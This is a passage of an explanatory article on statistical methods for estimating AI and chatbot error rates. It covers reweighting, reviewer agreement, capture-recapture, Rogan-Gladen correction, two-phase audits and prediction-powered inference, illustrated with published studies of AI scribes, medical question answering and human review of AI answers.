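Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of hard questions wrong and 2% of easy ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 16%. If only a tenth of real questions are hard, the error rate in real use is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%, less than a third of the test result.

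### When nobody knows what people ask

Reweighting is simple arithmetic, but outsiders rarely know the shares. In the same example, the base rate varies a great deal with the share of hard questions:

| Hard questions as a share of real use | Base rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 16% |

If an auditor knows only that between 5% and 30% of real questions are hard, the base rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 10.4%. Asking more test questions wouldn't narrow that range. An honest auditor would publish the whole range and the error rate for each kind of question, so that others can redo the calculation when better data appear.

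Questions the auditor never thought to ask are a bigger problem. Suppose a fifth of real use is unlike anything in the test, and the rest has an error rate of 4.8%. The tested part contributes 3.8 percentage points to the overall rate. The untested part could add between 0 and 20 points, so the overall rate could be as high as 23.8%.

The overall rate should also weight each chatbot by its share of voters' questions. ISD's 29% weights the six models equally, although their rates ranged from 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 39% for Meta's Muse Spark. If three quarters of voters' questions went to GPT-5.5 and the rest to Google's Gemini, at 16%, the combined rate would be about 12%.

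Search data, surveys and old public collections of conversations give some idea of what people ask chatbots, but people may ask a chatbot different things than they ask a search engine. The EBU used simple questions partly because it found little evidence on whether people commonly write more elaborate ones. AI companies could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how often people ask each kind of question, without releasing any conversations.

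### Comparing chatbots with people

An error rate also doesn't show whether a chatbot is worse than what people would otherwise use. Election staff might leave out a deadline too when someone calls. To find out how often they do, ISD could have put its questions to election staff by phone and had the same analysts grade transcripts of both sets of answers, without telling the analysts which came from a chatbot. Neither ISD nor the EBU compared chatbots with people, although the EBU acknowledges that all news organisations occasionally make the kinds of errors it looked for.

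Comparisons with other technology are easier to arrange. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Testing only the chatbots would have shown their mistakes, but not that switching to a search engine could make things worse.

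Comparisons need reweighting too, because the mix of questions can determine who has the lower error rate. Suppose that human experts get 25% of the hard questions and 4% of the easy ones wrong, while the chatbot still gets 30% and 2% wrong. On a test with equal numbers of each, the experts do better, with 14.5% wrong against the chatbot's 16%. If only a tenth of real questions are hard, the chatbot does better on those real questions overall, with 4.8% wrong against the experts' 6.1%.

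## Using second readers

The reader who judges whether each answer in a record review or an audit is wrong also makes mistakes. Comparing the verdicts of two independent readers can reveal errors that one of them missed and differences in how they apply the case definition. If some of the cases have a reference standard, such as an official table of doses, researchers can also calculate how often each reader is right on those cases.

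Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram because one may miss a cancer that the other sees. Reading medical records a second time helps for the same reason. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a committee reviewed the records of patients who had died in hospital, then reviewed the same records again later and found more adverse events. The two readings agreed well on whether an adverse event had happened, but only fairly well on whether it was preventable.

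### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 chatbot answers, each of which is either right or wrong, and disagree about 60 of them. One reviewer must be mistaken each time, so at least 60 of their 2,000 verdicts are wrong. They may also make the same mistake, for example by both accepting the same 20 wrong answers:

wrong verdicts = disagreements + 2 × shared mistakes = 60 + 2 × 20 = 100

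The reviewers are therefore wrong 5% of the time. Their 6% disagreement rate doesn't measure the mistakes they share, because it would be the same whether they shared none or 200.

It doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong either. Suppose the reviewers also correctly agreed that 30 other answers were wrong. With the 20 that both missed, that makes at least 50 wrong answers. The chatbot's error rate is then between 5%, if it was right in all 60 disputed cases, and 11%, if it was wrong in all of them.

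Some disagreements involve no mistake. Two competent doctors can differ on whether a colleague should have ordered a scan, and there may be no fact that settles it. A third reader can break the tie, but the result is a majority opinion rather than a correction.

### Cohen's kappa

When errors are rare, two readers will agree on most cases simply because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

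κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, each reader flags 50 of 1,000 answers:

| | Reader B: error | Reader B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: error** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Reader A: no error** | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

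The readers agree on 920 answers, or 92%. But if each had flagged 5% of the answers at random, they would have agreed on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The low agreement is easier to see in the table, where both readers flagged only 10 of the 90 answers that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on how common errors are. Suppose two readers each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, independently of each other. If half of the answers contain an error, the readers agree on 79% of answers and kappa is 0.58. If only 2% of answers contain an error, they agree on 90% and kappa falls to 0.18, though their skill hasn't changed. A low kappa for a rare error therefore doesn't prove that the readers are careless, so researchers should publish the whole table. Two readers who always make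 the same mistakes have a kappa of 1, so even a high kappa doesn't prove that readers are right.

### Doctors' opinions on preventable deaths

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer's *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001) examined how reviewers judge whether an error caused a death. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, doctors reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died at seven American veterans' hospitals. They rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, similar to the rates in earlier studies. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others who reviewed that death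 disagreed.

After accounting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three more months in good health with the best possible care. Press reports gave a national figure of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, which Hayward described as just an estimate.

Lucian Leape, who co-wrote the Institute of Medicine report, objected strongly in Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). He argued that an error still matters even if the patient was going to die soon anyway, and that the 0.5% came from reviews of just 62 unrepresentative patients. He also noted that the 6% was close to the 8% in the Harvard study. Hayward agreed that hospitals had extensive quality problems, but said many of the supposed errors were differences of opinion about difficult decisions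 in very sick patients.

Much of the gap between 6% and 0.5% therefore comes from changing the question from whether the patient would have survived to whether they would have lived well for three months. Later research supports the separate finding that reviewers disagree. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four doctors rated each of 480 deaths at a Canadian hospital from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). The reliability of a single doctor's rating was 0.14, where 1 is perfect. *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates*, a review of 23 studies, reports kappas as low as 0.10 for a single review.

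Averaging several readers' ratings makes them more reliable. If one reader's reliability is r, the standard formula for the average of k readers is:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single reader's reliability is r = 0.14, four readers together have a reliability of 0.39, and it takes 15 to reach 0.7. Kobewka and colleagues report 0.68 for four readers, which doesn't fit their figure for one reader, so it is safer not to assume that four are enough.

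Kobewka and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort the deaths by their pattern of ratings. The model put 8.4% of the deaths in a group they called possibly preventable, and a single doctor would have identified only about a quarter of those. But they warn that inconsistent reviewers tend to make rare events look more common than they are, because there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a missed case.

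They recommend counting less subjective things, such as mistakes in giving medication. The same advice applies to AI, because reviewers will agree far more often on whether a chatbot suggested a dose above the leaflet's limit than on whether its advice caused someone's death.

### When reviewers know how the case ended

*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* points out that hindsight bias can affect any study in which reviewers judge old cases. A related problem is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result.

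*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* tested outcome bias in an experiment at a Dutch medical centre. Sixty-two supervisors of trainee family doctors each read six short cases with an ambiguous diagnosis and scored the trainee's decisions from 1 to 10. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which said whether the patient did well or badly. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant the trainee's work was inadequate, so a one-point difference could easily turn a pass into a fail.

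The effect may depend on what reviewers have to judge. In *Investigators are human too*, participants held staff more responsible for an incident when it had a worse outcome, but rated incidents of every severity as similarly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5. The paper suggests that these high ratings could be hindsight bias, since participants knew the outcome in every case. Participants in both experiments judged people, and reviewers may treat a chatbot's mistakes differently.

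Reviewers of AI answers can keep hindsight from biasing their verdicts by judging each case twice. They first see only what the AI could have known and record a verdict they can't change. Then they learn what happened and judge again. The first verdict is appropriate if the case definition counts missed opportunities. If it counts every wrong answer, the second may be better, because the outcome can be legitimate evidence of an error, such as when code the AI wrote makes a program crash.

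### Estimating the errors that both readers missed

Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and checking what share of a second catch has marks. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works for errors. Suppose one reader finds 40 errors in a set of chatbot answers, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reader found 20 of the first reader's 40, so that reader seems to catch about half of all errors. If the 30 errors on the second list are half of the total, the total is 60:

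estimated total = first reader's errors × second reader's errors ÷ shared errors = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the readers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, which leaves about ten of the estimated 60 that neither found. With counts this small, the total could be from about 50 to 70 by chance alone.

The formula assumes that an error one reader finds is no easier for the other reader to find than any other error. This is often untrue. Suppose the answers contain the 60 errors that the formula gives, plus another 60 so subtle that neither reader could spot them. The readers would still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 60 when the true total was 120. Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors the readers overlooked by chance, but not how many they were unable to recognise.

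The estimate can also be too high. If each reader wrongly flagged ten sound answers, with none in common, the lists would have 50 and 40 entries and the estimate would rise to 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100. Researchers should therefore confirm that the flagged errors are real before they compare the lists. Differences in the readers' expertise can also inflate the estimate. A pharmacist and a lawyer would find mostly different errors in the same conversations, and the small overlap would make it look as if they had both missed many others.

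### Models that share blind spots

Using AI models as readers makes shared blind spots more likely. If a researcher runs the same model twice and it finds the same 40 errors both times, the formula gives a total of 40 × 40 ÷ 40 = 40, which suggests that the model missed none, however many it actually missed.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deception by an AI. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Shi and colleagues didn't test two models from the same company, but such models probably share even more errors because they tend to have similar training.

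A human second reader may therefore add more than another model, even if the human is no more accurate. In the same study, the most common answer in groups of three people was correct on 62.5% of questions, slightly fewer than Sonnet's 65.3%. But on 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing correctly between the two would have given 78% accuracy. The methods that Shi and colleagues tried for making that choice did no better on average than relying on whichever was more accurate.

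### One set of medical notes, several error rates

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and measured how much the error rate depends on the readers and their instructions.

The researchers ran 142 consultations through the scribes and collected 565 notes. Doctors had recorded 57 of the consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Claude Opus 5 then searched each note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.

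Two models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, checked each of the 5,898 possible errors against the full note and transcript. They were told to reject a possible error if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, another OpenAI model had the deciding vote. The models confirmed 618 errors, or about one in ten, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one confirmed error. Different searches sometimes found the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

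Many of these errors would be hard to notice in a finished note. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. One replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That mistake could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

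To test the effect of the instructions, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 recheck 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors. The new instructions were to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note went into the patient's record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

| Reader and instructions | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
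|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instructions raised the share of possible errors that Claude confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Adding a second model and a deciding vote raised it by only one percentage point. Using GPT-5.5 instead of Claude as the reader almost doubled the share of notes with a confirmed error. If a hospital found confirmed errors in 28% of one scribe's notes and 55% of another's, the difference could therefore come from using different readers rather than from the scribes.

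The two models agreed on 86.2% of the full set of 5,898 items, but kappa was only 0.44 because both rejected most items, which made chance agreement likely. The tie-breaking model came from the same company as GPT-5.5, yet its verdict matched Claude's in 531 of 812 splits. A shared developer therefore doesn't guarantee the same verdicts, at least for models with the same instructions.

The strict instructions also changed which errors seemed common. The panel confirmed 32.2% of possible mistakes in doses and measurements, which a reader can check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of possible omissions, which require a judgement about what the note should contain. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, ten were rejected because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Researchers have to settle in the case definition whether these count as omissions, because a doctor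 who reads only the list of medicines won't see an allergy mentioned under family history.

### Did clinicians agree with the panel?

Fox, the lead author and a doctor, judged 30 of the possible errors without knowing the panel's verdicts. Fox accepted as genuine 20 of the 21 that the panel had confirmed and all nine that it had rejected. A clinician with no other role in the study then judged 16 others and accepted all of them, including four that the panel had rejected and 12 that it had confirmed.

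These checks suggest that most of the 618 findings are real, and that the panel also rejected many real errors. The 13 rejected cases came from 1,697 that the panel had rated as important before rejecting them. If most of those are real errors, the scribes made far more errors than the panel confirmed, but the sample is too small to show how many more. In a separate blind check of ten rejected omissions, Fox judged eight and thought the panel was entitled to reject all eight.

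Between them, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 cases, perhaps because they tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Mixing in made-up errors that the clinicians ought to reject would have tested it.

The panel also could not reveal errors that Claude Opus 5 was unable to recognise, because the same model searched for the errors, decided which were important enough to check, and then served as one of the readers. Nobody checked the 7,780 possible errors that it dropped as unimportant.

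All four authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its products in the study and published their prompts and results, but the company benefits from a finding that error rates are meaningless unless you know how they were measured. This concern applies least to the comparison of strict and lenient instructions, because others can repeat it. Fox and colleagues report that finding and checking errors in all 565 notes cost about $530.

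The 31.3% is not a base rate for scribes in real clinics. The share of notes with a confirmed error ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on where the consultations came from, and the researchers chose the mix. The scribes also had no patient records to draw on. Leaving out invented names, sexes and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the rate to 24.8%. The study didn't include notes written by doctors, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than doctors do.

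### How well people catch AI errors

Human reviewers miss many AI errors, particularly when they see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. Shi and colleagues recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions, some with a model's help and some without. In one form of help, Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini split the task into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers for people to check.

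| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Correct when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Correct overall, with Sonnet's help | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Correct overall, with Gemini's help | 62.5% | 64.5% |

The model's help made people much worse at catching its mistakes. Overall accuracy barely changed because they did better on questions that the model got right, so someone who looked only at the overall figures would conclude that the help was harmless. Offering alternatives did little to stop people from missing the model's mistakes. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions rarely chose the right one, doing so 11% of the time on questions about lying by AI models.

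Shi and colleagues collected the answers with and without help in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They judged whether a model was wrong by its answer in a separate test, which may not match the advice people saw. They also chose tasks that were difficult for models and hired members of the public rather than specialists, so the 20.6% is not a typical catch rate for expert reviewers.

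Doctors seem to have similar trouble. Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre on human error at the American hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which doctors used AI-written drafts to reply to patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Ratwani says this is because people are generally bad at watching for occasional mistakes. The figure would be more useful if we knew how many doctors took part and how obvious the errors were.

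Noticing an error may not make people more careful either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants resisted some of an unhelpful assistant's false claims, but didn't become more sceptical of the assistant when nobody told them whether they had been right. A reviewer who spots one wrong dose may therefore read the next answer no more carefully than before.

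Automated readers don't solve the problem by themselves. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which unaided clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported them in 24.4% of the same notes. Without a reference standard, we can't tell whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer flagged many sound notes.

### A protocol for double reading

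The following procedure addresses most of these problems. It works for human readers, AI models or one of each.

1. **Write the instructions and test them.** Have the readers try them on about 50 practice cases, tell them which errors they missed, and rewrite any rule that they interpret differently. Then leave the instructions unchanged for the real sample.
2. **Choose readers without a stake in the result.** For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, researchers assigned 67 experienced doctors to hospitals with which they had no previous connection. If the readers are models, use different companies' models and add a person for at least some of the cases.
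3. **Hide anything that could sway them.** This includes the name of the AI system, the user's reaction, what happened afterwards, whether a trigger flagged the case and what the other reader decided.
4. **Add cases with known answers.** Some should contain planted errors, to measure how many the readers miss. Others should contain sound answers presented as suspicious, to find out whether the readers accept every flag. Leave all of these out when calculating the error rate.
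5. **Get an independent verdict first.** Readers can look up facts, but they shouldn't see an AI's verdict until they have recorded their own.
6. **Use the same number of readers for every case.** Shi and colleagues found that some of their early data had about seven answers per question without AI help and three with it. The larger groups were more accurate simply because more people voted, which made the help look worse than it was.
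7. **Send disagreements to a third reader.** This reader should judge the case before seeing the other verdicts. Include a random sample of cases on which the first two agreed, because both may have been wrong. In the hospital study, reviewers discussed every death that they considered at all avoidable with an expert. This could remove false alarms but couldn't recover avoidable deaths that they had wrongly passed.
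8. **Publish the standard along with the rate.** Readers of the results need the exact instructions, the version of any model, the table of verdicts before anyone resolved the disagreements, and the name of whoever paid for the work.

If reading every case twice is impractical, a second reader can read a random fifth of the sample. That is usually enough to reveal a serious difference in standards, though the second reader will find fewer of the errors that the first reader missed.

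For the 1,000 answers in the kappa example, the published results might show that both readers flagged 10 answers, that one reader but not the other flagged 80 more, and that a third reader upheld 35 of those 80 flags. The main estimate would then be 45 errors in 1,000, or 4.5%. Counting only the answers that both of the first two readers flagged would give 1%, and counting every flagged answer would give 9%.

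## Correcting the count for reviewers' mistakes

Publishing 1%, 4.5% and 9% side by side shows how much an error rate depends on the reviewers, but it doesn't show which figure is closest to the truth. Researchers can narrow the choice by measuring how often the reviewers are wrong. The *sensitivity* of a reviewer, whether a person or an AI model, is the share of real errors the reviewer flags, and *specificity* is the share of error-free answers the reviewer passes.

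### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a reviewer flags 10% of a chatbot's answers. On answers with known verdicts, the same reviewer had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

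Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the example it gives 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer flagged about 53 real errors and 47 sound answers, and missed another 13 errors.

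The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags sound answers at the same rate as wrong ones. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when the index is 0, because the reviewer's flags then contain no information about the true rate.

Small changes in specificity matter far more than small changes in sensitivity, as the corrected rates for the same 10% of flags show:

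| | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity 0.60** | 0% | 9.1% | 15.3% |
| **Sensitivity 0.80** | 0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| **Sensitivity 0.95** | 0% | 5.6% | 9.6% |

A reviewer with a specificity of 0.90 would flag 10% of answers even if all were sound, so if the reviewer flags 10%, the corrected estimate of the error rate is zero. When errors are rare, a few false alarms can account for the whole count. If 1% of answers are wrong, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 5.75% of answers, compared with 5% if none are wrong. About 86% of the flags in the first case are false alarms.

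If the measured specificity is slightly too low, the corrected rate can be negative. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend titles missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Uncertainty in the reviewer's accuracy

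Researchers only ever have estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so the confidence interval has to reflect uncertainty in both of them as well as in the flagged rate. Rogan and Gladen proposed an interval that does this, but according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* it performs poorly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a newer one for AI reviewers. Without its small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is:

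1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁) ÷ (se + sp − 1)

Here f is the fraction of n answers that the reviewer flagged, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. We estimate se from m₁ known errors and sp from m₀ answers known to be correct.

Suppose the reviewer read 2,000 answers, and researchers measured sensitivity on 100 known errors and specificity on 200 sound answers. Treating both measurements as exact would give an interval of 4.9% to 8.4% around the estimate of 6.7%. The full formula gives 2.5% to 10.9%, and the small-sample adjustments change this to 1.8% to 10.6%. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Having the reviewer read a million answers instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin only from 4.2 percentage points to 3.8, so it would be better to spend the money on labelling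 more sound answers.

An apparent finding can disappear once researchers include all this uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers. The judge had correctly passed 91 of 94 pairs in a test, a specificity of 0.968, so the correction set any flagged rate below 3.2% to zero. The judge made only three mistakes in that test, so its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

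Lee and colleagues also compared the correction with having experts label a random sample of answers, without an AI reviewer. For the same number of expert labels, the correction gives a more precise estimate with a reviewer whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 only if between 17% and 83% of answers are wrong. Even if both are 0.99, the error rate has to be above about 1%. For rare errors, the basic correction is therefore often a worse use of experts' time than simple random review.

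### Two-phase audits

A *two-phase audit* gets more out of the same experts. A cheap reviewer, often an AI model, first judges every answer. Experts then read a random sample of the answers it flagged and another of the answers it passed. As with any stratified sample, the estimate weights each group by its share of all answers:

error rate = share flagged × error rate among flagged + share not flagged × error rate among not flagged

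In this invented audit, an AI reviewer judges 100,000 answers and experts have time to read 1,000 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Answers that experts read | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Errors that experts found | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| Error rate in the sample | 50% | 2% | 11.6% |
| Estimated errors among all answers | 5,000 | 1,800 | 6,800 |

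The estimated error rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%, with an interval of about 5.7% to 7.9%. A simple random sample would need nearly 2,000 expert readings to be as precise.

The audit also measures the AI reviewer's accuracy on the answers whose errors are being counted, so there is no need to assume that its accuracy on some other test carries over. The reviewer caught about 5,000 of 6,800 errors, a sensitivity of 0.74, and its specificity was 0.95.

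Reading 800 unflagged answers to find 16 errors is tedious, but researchers who skip them can't tell how many errors the reviewer missed or how those differ from the ones it found. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. It wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the other jobs as remote, so anyone who checked only the adverts it flagged would have been satisfied. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, often because a long advert mentioned remote work only once. Long adverts tended to be for better-paid jobs, and the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. An AI reviewer may likewise miss errors that are more or less harmful than those it finds.

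Errors among unflagged answers also contribute most of the uncertainty. In the invented audit, each unflagged answer that was reviewed represents about 112 answers, so finding one more error would add about 112 to the estimated total. In Farahat's audit, a single reviewed advert could represent 300.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a two-phase design to study AI systems that make a series of decisions about a hospital patient. An AI judge scored every decision in 300 cases. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds then scored each decision in a stratified random sample, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. After weighting, 55.2% of the hospital cases in which the AI reached an acceptable final diagnosis included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The study was designed to measure potential harm,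 but this was where the AI judge and the clinicians disagreed most, so the judge's scores alone would have been least reliable there.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is a related method for when experts read one random sample from the whole population. It starts with the AI reviewer's flagged rate for all answers and subtracts the amount by which the AI overcounted in the experts' sample:

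error rate = AI's rate for all answers − (AI's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

Suppose the AI flags 10% of all answers. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 11%, while experts find errors in 7.3%. The AI overcounted by 3.7 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 10% − 3.7% = 6.3%. If the AI had undercounted, the correction would raise the estimate.

Plain prediction-powered inference relies on the AI's verdicts heavily even if they are poor. A tuned version adds a weight, λ:

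error rate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (AI's rate for all answers − AI's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the AI. The best value here is close to the difference between the error rates of flagged and unflagged answers. In the sample, 55 of the 110 flagged answers and 18 of the 890 unflagged ones were wrong, so λ is about 0.48 and the estimate is 7.3% − 0.48 × 1% = 6.8%.

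The next table compares the precision of these methods for the population in the two-phase example, with 1,000 expert readings each.

| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on a random sample | 2.3 |
| Experts' verdicts alone | 1.6 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.3 |
| Two-phase audit | 1.1 |

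In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples the tuned version is at least as precise as the plain one, and the plain one is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the reviewer is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, out of a possible 100.

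The tuned method helps most when the AI's verdicts correlate strongly with the experts'. If the correlation is ρ, the method multiplies the effective number of expert readings by up to 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²). In the example ρ is 0.57, so 1,000 readings are worth about 1,490. If ρ were 0.3, they would be worth only 1,100.

Rogan-Gladen does have one advantage when researchers measure a reviewer's accuracy on a test set with many more errors than ordinary use contains, as they often do. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased in this case, while Rogan-Gladen remains correct as long as the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings.

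### An audit of cardiology answers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) audited both the claims an AI verifier rejected and a sample of those it accepted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into separate claims and checked each against passages from European guidelines. The researchers repeated this three times, with four ways of searching the guidelines.

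The verifier rejected 606 claims in its first round of checks. After reviewing all of them, the researchers concluded that only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. The verifier was wrong about 235, and the other 87 agreed with another source or with a different version of the guidelines.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had accepted, they had GPT-5.4 judge 300 accepted claims again. It disputed 11 of them. A specialist in internal medicine then read all 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

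| | Accepted claims in the sample | Claims the doctor read | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by GPT-5.4 | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |

The weighted miss rate is:

289/300 × 2/89 + 11/300 × 3/11 = 2.2% + 1.0% = 3.2%

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. Dividing five errors by 100 claims would give 5%, which is too high because disputed claims made up 11% of the claims the doctor read but less than 4% of the sample. Masimov and colleagues write that the unweighted figure would be roughly three times too high, but by their numbers it is about 1.6 times the weighted figure.

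The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so even a 3.2% error rate means about 452 of them could be wrong, with a range of 95 to 963. If these claims come from the same round of checks as the 606 rejected ones, the verifier caught 284 of about 736 errors, or 39%. Masimov and colleagues report that a single run caught 36% to 41%, but their figure leaves out errors that the verifier missed in every run.

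All five errors in the accepted claims were subtle. Two answers gave a threshold for a rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another overstated the strength of a recommendation. A doctor in a hurry could easily accept either mistake.

The interval is probably too narrow because the researchers checked each answer under four search methods, so the same claim could appear several times among the accepted claims. Two of the five errors were in fact the same mistake. The result also depends heavily on two errors among 89 claims, since a third error would have raised the estimate to 4.2%. One doctor, who is also an author, did all the reading. The verifier's accuracy on fixed guidelines may not carry over to questions with less definite answers.

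GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it may have failed to dispute its own mistakes. That would make the disputes less useful for finding errors, but it wouldn't bias the weighted estimate, because the doctor also read a random sample of the claims that GPT-5.4 didn't dispute.

### When the measured accuracy is wrong

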